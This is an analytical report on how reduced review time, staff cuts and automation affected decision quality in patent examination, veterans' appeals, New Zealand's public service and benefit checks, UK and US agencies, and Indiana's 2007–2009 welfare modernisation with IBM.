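By law, an examiner must grant a patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it. Finding a reason takes work, so examiners with less time can be expected to grant more patents.

Frakes and Wasserman used about 1.2 million applications that roughly 9,000 examiners had decided by July 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so an examiner's promotion should not change the quality of the applications they receive. In simplified form, the main regression is

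$$\text{Grant}_{ait} = \gamma_i + \lambda_t + \beta\,\text{Grade}_{it} + \delta\,\text{Experience}_{it} + \varepsilon_{ait}$$

for application $a$, examiner $i$ and year $t$. The term $\gamma_i$ absorbs each examiner's general leniency, so the regression compares examiners with themselves before and after promotion. The term $\lambda_t$ absorbs whatever affected all examiners in the same year.

Between GS-7 and GS-14, the time per application roughly halved, and the grant rate rose by 10.3 percentage points when controlling for experience and by 18.6 points without that control. The average grant rate was 68%. Examiners in higher grades also based a smaller share of their refusals on obviousness, which takes especially long to establish because they have to piece together several earlier documents.

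Examiners who grant more patents may not be making worse decisions, so Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. The share of US patents that both offices also allowed was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

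Promotion gives examiners less time, and at the highest grades it also lets them approve their own work. The lack of checking might raise the grant rate at those grades, but the rate also rose after earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. It jumped after each promotion and then usually fell as the examiner spent years in the same grade. This pattern is more consistent with examiners learning to cope with less time than with examiners no longer trying.

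A later study, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), examined a change in examiners' time that did not depend on promotions. In 2010 the Patent Office gave all examiners two more hours per application, and the study found that the quality of patents on secondary features of drugs, such as how a patient takes them, then improved. Promotions, which reduce examiners' time, had the opposite effect on these patents, and their European approval rate fell by about 10 points. Promotions had no such effect on patents for active ingredients, which are easier to assess. Less time therefore seems to reduce quality most in cases that need more judgement, which are the cases that automation leaves to people.

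The same study estimated that giving examiners 50% more time for secondary drug patents would save more in later lawsuits than it would cost. The overall benefit to society is less certain, because weaker patent protection might discourage the development of new drugs.

An examiner who runs out of time has to choose the option that needs no justification. For someone reviewing software's decisions, that usually means accepting them, particularly where officials must explain in writing why they disagree, as at the Swedish employment service. Rushed reviewers would then miss errors even if they had no automation bias. However, Frakes and Wasserman studied the effect of halving a review time of many hours, so their results cannot show how much worse a review becomes when it shrinks from 30 minutes to 3.6.

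The evidence from offices that decide benefits and asylum claims is weaker, because much of it is opinion. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite a 2008 survey in which 65% of US asylum officers said they had too little time to decide cases thoroughly. These answers are plausible, but they do not measure how many decisions were wrong.

It is unclear whether faster processing has made the Department of Veterans Affairs' decisions on claims worse, because nobody has published a consistent error rate from outside the department for the years before and after the speedup. According to NOTUS, the department's backlog of claims older than 125 days fell from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to about 70,000 in 2026, partly under higher quotas and with more automation. The department reports that the share of claims without errors rose from about 79% to 83%. But an official in its inspector general's office said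 that auditors find more errors than the department does, because the department uses a limited checklist. The number of pending requests for a second review has also doubled since January 2025, though faster decisions would produce more requests even if their quality stayed the same.

### Sampling and quality review

The size of a quality sample determines which errors it is likely to contain. If a share $p$ of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of $n$ cases contains at least one error is

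$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If one in a thousand is wrong, the agency needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only half, the sample must be twice as large.

Finding one error shows a problem exists but gives a poor estimate of how common it is. A national sample can also miss a fault that affects only one office or type of claim. The 5,000 cases in the staffing example would be enough for samples of about 300 from each of 16 offices. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a recommendation by ACUS, the federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, suggests combining random samples with targeted checks and reviews by colleagues.

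Appeals are a poor substitute for sampling, not least because people who wrongly receive a benefit rarely appeal.

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals about veterans' benefits, has long checked random samples of its draft decisions. Its lawyers check about 300 of roughly 6,000 drafts a month, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda 2023), testimony for the audit office of the US Congress. This is enough to estimate the monthly accuracy rate to within five percentage points. In the 2022 financial year, the lawyers found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they checked under the newer of two appeal procedures. If the same rate applied to all 23,529 decisions under that procedure, about 1,900 contained errors, most of them in cases that nobody had sampled.

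Errors may have gone uncorrected even in the sampled cases. When reviewers found an error, they sent a memo to the judge, who decided whether to correct it, and the Board did not record what happened next. In 2020 and for half of 2022, the Board also stopped tracking why a higher court returned its decisions. Officials attributed this gap to staffing problems.

*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) tests whether such reviews help. For nearly 15 years, the Board had randomly selected 5% to 10% of its draft decisions for review by full-time lawyers, who told the judges about legal errors before the decisions went out. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should otherwise have been alike. Across nearly 600,000 cases, the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court overturned the decision.

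The Board's internal records suggested that this was because the reviewers were supposed to correct errors, but their findings also determined the accuracy rate that the Board reported, and a stricter review would have lowered it. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme mainly to reassure Congress. Ames had run the Board's quality review office, so he knew the programme well, though the article also promotes an alternative that one of its authors had designed there.

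This result is compatible with the patent studies. The patent examiners had more time to make their own decisions, while the Board's lawyers checked other people's decisions for a narrow range of errors and could not require corrections. If an agency's reviewers had a similarly narrow task and as little authority, the agency could employ all 58 people in the staffing example and still correct few errors.

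## How job cuts are decided before the work has gone

A government normally sets an agency's budget before anyone knows how much work a new system will take over. If the budget assumes that the system will save staff time, the agency has to cut posts by a fixed date, whether or not the system works by then. Payments still have to go out on time, so managers are likely to take people from work without a daily deadline, such as quality sampling.

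### From a forecast to a smaller budget

The process often starts with a business case, the document in which an agency asks for money to buy software. The agency multiplies the minutes the software should save on each case by the number of cases and converts the total into a number of posts. Before the agency has the software, the finance ministry lowers its future budgets by the cost of those posts and may promise the money to someone else.

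A hypothetical agency with 500 caseworkers has a business case for new software, based on a predicted saving of 20% of their time. The finance ministry therefore cuts 100 posts from the start of the next year, but the software arrives a year late. During that year, 400 people have to do the work of 500, and they fall behind by 100 person-years. Once the software arrives and saves the full 20%, they can keep up with new cases but have no time for the backlog, which remains until the agency finds extra staff or abandons some of the work.

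If the software saves only 12%, and testing it and checking its decisions takes 15 people, the agency needs 455 staff. It has 400, so the backlog grows by 55 person-years every year.

Cutting early can still be a reasonable gamble. If the agency keeps all 500 caseworkers for the year and the software works on time, it has paid 100 people whom it did not need. Let $w$ be the pay saved by cutting a year early, $p$ the chance that the software is a year late, and $d$ the cost of a missing year's work. Cutting early saves money on average if

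$$w > p\,d$$

If the agency clears the backlog through overtime at one and a half times normal pay, $d$ is $1.5w$, and cutting early saves money on average as long as the chance of delay is below two-thirds. If late decisions also cost claimants as much as the agency saved in pay, $d$ rises to $2.5w$ and the limit falls to 40%. Claimants' losses do not appear in the agency's budget, so a finance ministry that looks only at the budget will cut too early.

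A budget can also depend on automation without specifying which posts will go. In a UK Parliament transcript, MPs asked Peter Schofield, then the top official in the British benefits department, how many jobs it could cut, and how quickly, before services got significantly worse. He replied that the department's spending settlement "implied quite a lot of work around use of digital technology and automation".

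### Why saved minutes are hard to turn into money

Small teams make it harder to reorganise work around saved minutes. If an AI assistant saves each of 1,000 officials 20 minutes of an eight-hour day, the total saving equals almost 42 full-time posts. But if the officials work in teams of 12, each team saves only half a post, so none can give up a full-time post. Some of the saved time also comes in pieces too short to handle another case, and staff may use it to check a file more carefully or answer a letter.

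An agency that does reorganise must also pay for the software and the work it creates. The yearly cashable saving $S$ is

$$S = c\,(P-Q)-L$$

where $P$ is the number of posts removed, $Q$ the number added for testing and oversight, $c$ the yearly cost of a post and $L$ the yearly cost of the software. Suppose the agency manages to remove 20 posts, adds six, and pays $80,000 for each post and $300,000 for the software. It saves $820,000 a year. A business case that put a price on every minute would have promised $3.3 million.

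A government can get around this problem by cutting budgets first and leaving agencies to decide which posts to cut. This makes the cash saving certain, but the amount of work may not fall with it. New Zealand has taken this approach.

### New Zealand's target of 55,000

In May 2026, New Zealand's finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced that the core public service would shrink by about 8,700 full-time equivalents, to about 55,000, by mid-2029. The core public service consists mainly of ministries and departments and excludes teachers, hospital staff, police and soldiers. 1News' *Thousands of public service jobs to go, major Govt shake-up announced* reports that the government planned to cut most agencies' operating budgets by 2% in the first year and by a further 5% in each of the next two. It exempted some core departments, including the one that runs prisons. Willis put the savings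 at NZ$2.4 billion over the forecast period, an average of NZ$597 million a year.

Willis said the public service had been "scared of AI" and that using it would become a basic expectation in every public body. She said the savings would go to health, schools, infrastructure, defence and the police. If AI saves less work than hoped, the government can return money to the agencies only by taking it from these services, borrowing or raising taxes.

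The budget cuts alone would force agencies to employ fewer people. Successive cuts of 2%, 5% and 5% leave a budget 11.6% lower. If an agency spent its whole budget on staff and pay rose by 2% a year, it could afford about 17% fewer people after three years. A later government that dropped the headcount target but kept the budgets would still get much of the reduction in staff.

New Zealand officials advised the government to cut public service jobs more slowly. *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026), by the public broadcaster RNZ, draws on 16 documents that the government released. In November 2025, officials discussed a cut to 57,400 jobs. They warned that the public service had not shrunk by so much since the reforms of the early 1990s, and that a cut of that size would put frontline services at risk. By April 2026 they were working towards 60,000 by 2029. Paul Goldsmith, the public service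 minister, then told them to "think about 55,000 as a starting point". They replied that this could increase the risks to performance, and recommended allowing more time, perhaps until 2031.

Officials also thought budgets were a better tool than a cap on staff numbers. They wrote that a cap alone could lead to worse services and regulatory failures.

Goldsmith justified the target by saying that core public servants had historically made up about 1% of the population, and that their share had grown to about 1.2% between 2017 and 2023. The public administration scholars Allen, Boston and Macaulay dispute this norm in *The push for a smaller public service*. They point out that New Zealand had 88,000 public servants in 1985, or 2.7% of its population of 3.3 million, and 35,000 in 1995, or just under 1% of 3.67 million. The norm therefore depends on the years one chooses. A share of the population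 also does not measure how many benefit claims or tax returns the staff have to handle.

RNZ found scores of pages of advice on the size of the cut, but little detailed modelling of how agencies would carry it out, what it would save or what more AI would cost. The government blacked out most of a key paper from 4 May, so officials may have done more modelling than the public can see. The Cabinet papers that were made public warned of slow efficiency gains from AI and digital technology, according to a report in the newspaper The Post cited in *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts* (Tilo, 2026). They also warned that a tight cap might lead agencies to use more contractors and consultants. An agency that did so would meet its staffing target but might save little, and would lose the contractors' knowledge when they left.

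The number of existing posts at risk is also higher than 8,700. The core public service employed 63,912 full-time equivalents at the end of June, so it would have to lose 8,912 to reach the target. Budget decisions over two years had created about 2,400 new roles. To make room for them, agencies would have to cut more than 11,000 existing posts, according to Tilo.

The government has promised since 2024 to cut the back office and protect the front line. The promise has some basis, since back-office staff outnumbered frontline staff by 4,500 by late 2025. But the Public Service Commission, which oversees the public service, told ministers that many back-office staff support frontline services indirectly and that careless cuts could slow the adoption of new technology. The government's list of back-office jobs includes IT specialists, lawyers and policy analysts. An agency needs them to turn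 a law into correct code and to notice when the code goes wrong. Cutting these jobs can therefore remove much of a government's oversight capacity, even if it keeps every caseworker.

### The case for cutting first

Sir Brian Roche, the head of the commission, disagreed with the officials who wanted more time. He told Goldsmith that he supported 55,000 by 2029 and was open to a lower number. "If it was my business and my money this is what I would do," he wrote. He described the reduction as a minimum, so that the government would capture the full value of AI. He admitted that it would be hard and that ministers and chief executives would have to tolerate more risk.

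Roche's case rested on more than AI. Since at least August 2025, he had been working on a plan to merge 42 agencies into 15 to 20 that would share their technology. He argued that the fragmented system imposed massive costs on the economy and a simpler one would deliver better services. He also wanted chief executives to find whole programmes to stop. If they do, some of the work will disappear even without automation.

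Roche also had reason to doubt that agencies would shrink without a firm limit. Earlier attempts to stop programmes had "very limited success", he wrote, and the government forecast that staff numbers would grow by 4% in 2026. An agency that can keep any time it saves has little reason to look for posts to cut. A deadline three years away also gives the public service time to shrink through attrition. To go from 63,912 to 55,000 staff by then, it would have to shrink by 4.9% a year. If 10% of its staff left each year, filling only about half of the vacancies would be enough.

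However, a firm limit does not ensure that the right posts are cut, because the staff who leave are not necessarily those whose work has gone. Some departments, including the one that runs prisons, are also growing, so others would have to shrink by more than the average.

Allen and colleagues add that agencies would lose experienced staff and outside consultants while merging and introducing AI, just when they needed more expertise to oversee it. They do not measure this predicted effect, but the government has not published evidence for its own prediction either. Allen and colleagues accept that some narrow trials of AI have had promising results, though such trials provide little evidence about whether a department can introduce AI, merge with another and cut its staff at the same time.

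### Plans made without a government

New Zealand's election on 7 November 2026 produced no clear winner. At the end of the month, the caretaker prime minister, Christopher Luxon, was still seeking support from the centrist Opportunity Party, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds 'constructive' coalition talks with Opportunity's Wong* (2026). Oliver (2026) writes in *Kingmaker or spoiler?* that a new government is unlikely before the new year. The 55,000 target may therefore change or be dropped.

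During the campaign, the commission asked chief executives how they would cut their departments' workforces by 15%. According to the Public Service Association's *Revealed* (2026), which cites an official release, it told them to find the cuts "proportionally and equally" and to involve only colleagues who had to know about the exercise. The chief executives had until 27 November to submit their final plans. The commission says no decisions have been made. It has withheld the plans, so outsiders cannot check whether they are based on a measured fall in work.

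Dividing job cuts equally among departments is simple and may seem fair, but it ignores how much work each department has automated. A department that already uses software to decide most of its cases would face the same cut as one where staff still decide every case by hand.

The commission has also proposed shrinking the Government Digital Delivery Agency, which leads the use of digital technology across the public service and opened inside the commission only in April 2026. The available figures come from the union, as reported in NEWS WIRE's AI-written article *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third* (2026). Permanent roles would fall from 158 to 113, and fixed-term roles from 14 to one. Because 24 of the permanent roles were vacant, cutting 45 of them would leave room for only 21 fewer permanent staff than the unit employed.

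The argument for the change is that a smaller unit with real influence might achieve more. The unit would stop running services, such as the government's main website, and advise other agencies instead. A review the commission released in July found that digital investment was fragmented and that the unit had little influence over funding, design and procurement. The union replies that the government would lose experience it needs for its digital plans, and that the proposal does not make clear who would support the websites. Consultation was due to end on 2 December, and the commission does not expect to have the final structure in place until mid-April 2027.

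### The benefit errors of 2026

The Ministry of Social Development (MSD), which pays New Zealand's benefits, learned in 2026 that a wrong staffing forecast can do a lot of harm. A 2025 law, which Parliament passed in just over five weeks, requires MSD to check at least every 52 weeks whether people on certain payments still qualify. The bill's explanatory note said that automated decisions would help administer the checks and free up frontline staff, according to NEWS WIRE's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026).

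The checks began in March 2026 and will cover about 330,000 people a year. Each person must confirm their circumstances by a deadline, or the ministry (MSD) suspends their payments. The ministry had expected a third of those who replied to report a change, but about 80% did, according to its *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). People also used paper more than the ministry had planned. Only about 46% of the reviews came in digitally, and staff had to assess around 80% of them, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*.

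The number of cases that needed a person was about 2.4 times the forecast. The ministry had started about 137,000 reviews by September. If everyone had replied, its staff would have had to assess about 110,000 of them instead of the forecast 46,000.

A software update added to the work by stopping some email alerts that told people they had new letters, so more people contacted the ministry. Automatic emails warning of suspension brought in still more enquiries. Staff could not process every form before its deadline, and some people lost payments even though they had replied on time.

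The ministry later found that delays had led to wrongful suspensions for 2,460 people on a main benefit, who were owed NZ$390 on average. The delays also affected 11,990 people on supplementary payments, such as help with rent, who were owed NZ$140 on average. Some people are in both groups, so adding the two figures would count them twice. Some people lost nothing because the ministry lifted the suspension before their next payment was due. The ministry has since paid the arrears and cleared the backlog.

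A separate error affected 16,270 pensioners and veterans. The ministry had meant to protect their Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating bills, from suspension, but the law lacked the necessary clause. A member of staff asked about a suspended payment on 30 April, two days after the season's payments began. Staff, claimants and MPs' offices then asked more questions, and each time the ministry correctly answered that the system was working as the law required. Senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August.

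In this case, some ministry staff could see the error but had no way to report it to someone who could question the rule. More reviewers in the same positions might have sent in more queries and received the same answer.

The ministry also did not know how many people the backlog had affected, and had to go through about 51,000 files one by one to find out. Luxon had told Parliament he was confident that nobody had wrongly lost a main benefit through processing delays. He later apologised for the suspensions but insisted that his answer had been correct at the time, because he had only just found out about them (Crimp, 2026, *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out*, RNZ). The suspensions had already happened when he answered, so the answer was wrong even if he gave it in good faith.

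Unions and ministers disagree about whether job cuts contributed to the errors. The ministry has lost more than 700 roles, almost 10% of its workforce, according to the Public Service Association's *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026). The union says the errors would not have happened without the cuts. That is hard to believe in the case of the missing clause, which would have stopped the same payments however many caseworkers the ministry had.

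The claim is more plausible for the backlog, because a larger ministry could have moved more people to the queue. But nobody has published how many staff processed the forms, or how many would have done so without the cuts. The forecast was so inaccurate that the ministry would probably have assigned too few people even at its old size. Job cuts may have prolonged the shortage and made it harder to fix, but the evidence does not show that they caused it.

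The errors are evidence of the danger in planning for a mostly automated process before testing how many cases will need a person. They are weak evidence against automated decisions, since the Public Service Association itself described the law change as "processed by real people". A trial with a few thousand claimants would probably have shown that far more than a third had changes to report. The ministry's review recommends better workload forecasts, with someone independent to challenge them. The ministry expects the checks to take less staff time after the first year, because its records will be more up to date.

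### British tax staff and exit schemes

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, cut staff, expecting taxpayers to move from the telephone to online services. Many did, but demand for phone help fell less than the authority had planned. In *HMRC customer service* (2024), the National Audit Office found that the average wait for an adviser rose from about 5 minutes in 2018–19 to almost 23 minutes in the first 11 months of 2023–24. The auditors advised the authority to give new services time to settle and to assess their effect before cutting staff.

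In March 2024 HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, announced that it would close its self-assessment helpline for half of every year. It withdrew the plan a day later after an outcry, and the government soon gave it another £51 million for its phone service. The episode concerned access to advice, so it does not show that automated tax decisions got worse. But someone who cannot reach an adviser will find it harder to report a mistake.

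The government has since set a wider target. In March 2025 Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, asked departments to cut their administrative costs by 15% by the end of the decade, and said she expected about 10,000 jobs to go. She set aside £150 million for exit schemes, which pay staff to leave voluntarily. A department can turn down an application to leave, which gives it more control over who leaves than ordinary attrition does, but it can use that control to protect oversight only if it knows which staff understand its automated systems. The deadline is more than three years away, so the effect on services is not yet clear.

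### Fast cuts in the United States

American agencies cut staff much faster in 2025, mostly without waiting for a forecast of what software could do. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, announced in February that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. It has lost about 14% of its workforce. Its leaders have promised to make up for the loss with technology, but people left before anyone could measure how much work the technology would save. The agency moved some staff from local offices to its national phone line in 2025, which helped callers but left fewer people to handle claims.

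The Department of Veterans Affairs first planned to cut about 80,000 posts to return to its 2019 staffing level. Like New Zealand's historical norm, this target was based on an earlier headcount, and it did not account for a 2022 law that had made many more veterans eligible for benefits. In July 2025 the department dropped its plan for mass dismissals and said that almost 30,000 people would leave by the end of September, largely through resignations and retirements. It said it had exempted critical posts from its offers to leave early. Such an exemption limits deliberate cuts to the staff who process claims, but they can still resign, and higher quotas may give them a reason to do so.

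An official at the Department of Agriculture has called it "untenable" to have a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks a system's output before it takes effect. The official was talking about IT and AI tools, not decisions on benefits. State agencies decide who receives food assistance, the department's largest benefit, and the remark is not evidence that any of them has stopped reviewing cases.

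## Removing local caseworkers: Indiana's welfare offices, 2007 to 2009

From October 2007, the US state of Indiana replaced local welfare caseworkers with online forms, call centres and a computerised work queue. The change affected food assistance (SNAP, formerly food stamps), cash assistance for poor families with children (TANF), and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. It went so badly that the state stopped expanding the system in January 2009 and ended its contract with IBM, the lead contractor, that December. Only some counties had switched when the expansion stopped, so economists could later estimate how many people lost benefits because of the change.

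State employees still made the final decision on each claim, although researchers usually call the project automation. Indiana's software mainly collected applications and distributed the work, unlike the fraud and debt systems in Michigan and Australia. The case is therefore better evidence about removing the officials who know the claimants than about letting software decide.

### The state's reasons

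Governor Mitch Daniels called Indiana's welfare system the worst in America. He complained of fraud, waste, high error rates and very poor service, as Justice David (2016) records in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, the state supreme court's first ruling on the state's contract with IBM.

Some of these complaints had a basis. The welfare agency reported that 48% of clients had found it difficult to reach their caseworker, and that courts had convicted 15 employees and 21 accomplices of welfare fraud (*FSSA releases details of new eligibility system*, Around Fort Wayne). Officials thought personal relationships between caseworkers and claimants invited such fraud. The complaint about errors was weaker, because Indiana's error rates in food assistance were only slightly above the national average in 2007 and below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan, according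 to Wu and Meyer's *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023).

The state also expected to save money. In *Governor accepts recommendation to modernize FSSA eligibility processes* (2006), the Office of Governor Mitch Daniels put the cost at $1.6 billion over ten years, compared with $2.1 billion if the agency modernised the system itself. The promised saving of $500 million was the difference between these two forecasts, not a cut in existing spending. The office also promised that people could still apply in person and that each phase would succeed before the next began.

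Two other states had already tried to replace caseworkers with technology. Florida introduced online questionnaires in 2004 and reduced its welfare staff. According to Wu and Meyer, it then asked thousands of community organisations, with little funding or training, to give claimants access to computers and help with casework. This moved some of the work to people the state did not pay. Texas hired the consulting firm Accenture in 2005 to computerise decisions on children's health insurance, but cancelled the contract in 2007 after a trial in two counties wrongly ended thousands of cases. Indiana modelled its plan on an earlier Texan system of "remote eligibility" and began its rollout in 2007, the same year Texas cancelled the contract.

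### A task queue instead of a caseload

Indiana signed a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion with IBM in December 2006. From March 2007, about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to private call centres run by IBM and its partners. The state had promised them equal or better pay. The employees who stayed with the state kept the power to decide who was eligible.

Before the change, each caseworker had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the whole application. Under the new system, people applied online or by phone, sent documents by fax or as scans, and waited for a call-centre worker to interview them. The software divided each case into tasks and put them in a queue for staff across the state. Applicants spoke to a different person each time they called.

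With a shared queue, nobody has to wait for one particular caseworker who is ill or busy, and workers who cannot choose their files have less opportunity to collude with claimants. But each new worker on a claim has to read the file, so a queue can create work even when the number of staff and claims stays the same. As an invented example, suppose a claim needs five contacts of 20 minutes, plus ten minutes for anyone who sees the file for the first time. A personal caseworker would spend 110 minutes on it, while five different workers would spend 150. If the old arrangement kept staff busy 80% of the time, the queue would give them 109% of the work they could do, and the backlog would grow without limit.

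IBM started with 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, because the state expected the switch to be harder in the most populous ones. Problems appeared immediately, but the state approved 27 more counties in March 2008 and another 20 in May. That brought the total to 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, with 48% of the state's caseload, though Indianapolis never switched.

### How the work piled up

The call centres soon left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. Wu and Meyer, drawing on a book by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, report about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost documents by early 2009. The two figures may not count exactly the same thing. If they do, the number of documents grew about 26-fold while the combined population of the converted counties grew about four and a half times, so the number per resident rose almost sixfold.

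The workload grew partly through bad luck. In *Caseworkers vs Computers*, Eubanks (2013) describes how the recession, the floods of 2008 and wider federal eligibility for food stamps more than doubled the number of applications. The state also introduced a health insurance plan, which attracted far more applicants than forecast. But the system created extra work too. Claimants had to resubmit documents that the agency had held only on paper, and without a caseworker to guide them they made more mistakes on their forms.

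Staff who had fallen behind could often finish a case fastest by denying it, and a single missing document was enough to do so. They often treated mistakes as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices did not explain the mistake, so people could not easily correct it. Interview calls sometimes came hours or days late, and an applicant who missed one could lose the claim for being "uncooperative". Some call-centre workers recommended denials prematurely to make their work look more timely. Applicants who were denied had to apply again or appeal, which could take months.

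Time pressure favoured denials in Indiana because a missing document was enough reason to deny an application, whereas it leads US patent examiners to approve more applications. Denials saved less work than they seemed to, because eligible people who applied again went back into the queue.

The contract made this problem worse by giving IBM a financial reason to be quick before it had one to be accurate. Eubanks writes in *Automating Inequality* that response time in the call centres was a key performance indicator, while the accuracy of decisions was not. The contract did contain accuracy targets with penalties, as David's ruling shows, but they applied only once the system was running in every county, which never happened. Some penalties for slowness applied earlier, though these were small. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Official admits welfare privatization lacks personal touch* puts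 the sanctions at about $260,000 at a time when the state was demanding repairs. IBM's fees came to more than $437 million in all.

Appeals could correct a wrong denial, but sometimes too late. Eubanks told NPR (2018) about a woman named Young, who lost her benefits for "failure to cooperate" and could no longer afford her medication or rent. She died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day.

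Senior officials praised the system during this time. In May 2008 the head of the agency told lawmakers that the state was serving more people, and faster, than ever before. That October, a senior agency official rated IBM mostly nine or ten out of ten, and in December Daniels called the new system "far better" than the old one. In March 2009 the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits, badly sorted documents and high staff turnover.

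### Comparing converted and unconverted counties

The recession pushed people onto benefits across Indiana, so enrolment before and after the switch is a poor measure of the new system's effect. Wu and Meyer instead compared the 59 converted counties with 31 of the 33 others. They left out the two most populous counties, which include Indianapolis and part of the Chicago area, because no converted county resembled them. They linked the monthly benefit records of nearly three million recipients to federal tax records.

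They used a method called difference-in-differences. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose both groups of counties start with 100 recipients for every thousand residents. A year later, the converted counties have 95 and the others have 112. The converted counties have lost only 5% of their recipients, but they have 15% fewer than they would have had if they had followed the others. The regression for average effects is

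$$\log y_{ct} = \mu_c + \lambda_t + \beta D_{ct} + \gamma X_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

where $y_{ct}$ is the number of people enrolled in county $c$ in month $t$, and $D_{ct}$ is 1 once the county has converted and 0 otherwise. As in the patent regression, $\mu_c$ and $\lambda_t$ absorb lasting differences (here between counties) and shared shocks (here by month), while $X_{ct}$ contains the size and make-up of the population. The coefficient $\beta$ is the estimated effect. A second version estimates it separately for each quarter before and after the switch.

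The method assumes parallel trends: without the new system, enrolment in the two groups would have kept changing at the same rate. The groups could still differ in other ways, such as median household income, which was about $45,000 in the converted counties and $55,000 in the others. Food assistance enrolment had moved together in the two groups for almost 18 years, as had unemployment rates.

Past trends cannot guarantee that the groups would have stayed parallel, so Wu and Meyer made further checks. Unemployment continued to move similarly in both groups during the recession. The results changed little when they left out the 26 counties that floods had damaged most, or when they added counties just across the state border to the comparison. They also built a "synthetic Indiana" from a weighted mix of other states. At the worst point, food assistance in the whole state was about 10% lower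 than in the synthetic Indiana, which is plausible given that only half of the caseload had moved to the new system.

Wu and Meyer also checked for effects on programmes that IBM did not handle, where there should have been none. They found almost no effect on Social Security pensions and Medicare, but a fall of 2% to 3% in Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. They suggest that caseworkers used to tell people about this benefit, but the fall could also mean that the two groups of counties differed in some other way. An unexplained difference of this size would matter little for the large effects on food and cash assistance, but it is about as large as the effect on Medicaid.

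| | Food assistance | Cash assistance | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment one year after conversion | 15% lower | 24% lower | 4% lower |
| Average over three years | 10% lower | 19% lower | 3% lower |
| Six years after conversion | 3% lower, not statistically significant | no difference | 2% lower |
| Change in the share of recipients leaving each month | up 0.74 percentage points | up 1.05 points | up 0.04 points, not statistically significant |
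| Usual time between renewals | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |

The Medicaid gap was still there four years after the state abandoned IBM's system, but this is the least certain of the results. IBM converted whole regions at once, and when Wu and Meyer allowed for this in their margins of error, the effect on Medicaid was no longer statistically significant. The effects on food and cash assistance over the first three years remained significant, though only at the 10% level. Cash assistance probably recovered fully because Indiana limits how long people can receive it, so most people enrolled in 2007 would have left the program by then anyway.

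### Who lost benefits

Recipients must periodically prove that they still qualify, and each renewal is another chance to lose a document or miss a call. If 10% of eligible people failed each renewal, a programme would lose 10% of them a year with one annual renewal and 19% with two. Differences in how often programmes required renewal could explain why cash assistance lost the most people and Medicaid the fewest. But cash assistance also serves poorer families, who might find any paperwork harder.

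Wu and Meyer separated these explanations by looking at people who had received all three benefits just before the rollout. Among them, enrolment over the next three years was 11.5% lower in cash assistance, 4.2% lower in food assistance and almost unchanged in Medicaid. Because these were the same people, the demands of each programme mattered more than the kind of people in it.

The new system also turned away different people from food assistance at application than at renewal. New recipients in the converted counties had 8.9% lower average incomes over the three years to 2007 than new recipients elsewhere, and a 6.7% higher rate of disability, so the people who gave up or failed at the application stage were mostly the better-off ones. At renewal, the people who dropped out in the converted counties had 7.9% lower incomes and a 5.1% higher rate of disability than those who dropped out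 elsewhere.

An agency that looked only at its remaining recipients would have missed this. They were slightly needier on average than recipients had been before, which could be mistaken for a sign that benefits were going to the right people.

Some of the people who lost benefits may not have been eligible. Overpayments in food assistance fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, as the state had hoped, but the figures include the counties that kept their caseworkers. Wu and Meyer measured enrolment, not whether each decision was correct, so a 15% fall does not mean that 15% of recipients were wrongly denied. However, they found that the poorest and most disabled people were overrepresented among those who left, which makes it likely that many people were wrongly denied.

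### Causes that the comparison cannot separate

The converted counties lost their personal caseworkers at the same time as they got new software, remote processing by a private contractor, poorly trained call-centre staff and stricter treatment of mistakes. So Wu and Meyer can estimate the combined effect of these changes, but not how much each contributed.

Outsourcing is a partial exception, because IBM began the contract by helping to process applications in all 92 counties under the old procedures. Any effect common to all counties would cancel out in the comparison, so the measured gap probably comes mainly from the new way of working. If outsourcing also reduced enrolment in the unconverted counties, the effect of the whole contract was larger than the estimate.

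The case is also weak evidence about the effects of dismissals, because most of the staff were transferred employees. A former caseworker in a call centre might know the rules as well as before, but would no longer know the family on the phone. Oversight capacity can therefore fall even if the number of staff stays the same. High turnover probably then removed some knowledge of the rules too.

The lawsuits did not settle what caused the failures either. IBM blamed the state's decision to reduce face-to-face meetings, while the state blamed IBM's performance. The first trial judge blamed both, citing "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition", according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana can’t collect on IBM welfare lawsuit, judge rules*. The state supreme court held in 2016 that IBM had seriously breached the contract. It dismissed IBM's argument about the plan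 to reduce meetings because IBM would presumably not have signed if it had thought the plan unworkable. That is a reasonable view of a contract, but it does not explain why people lost their benefits.

### The hybrid system

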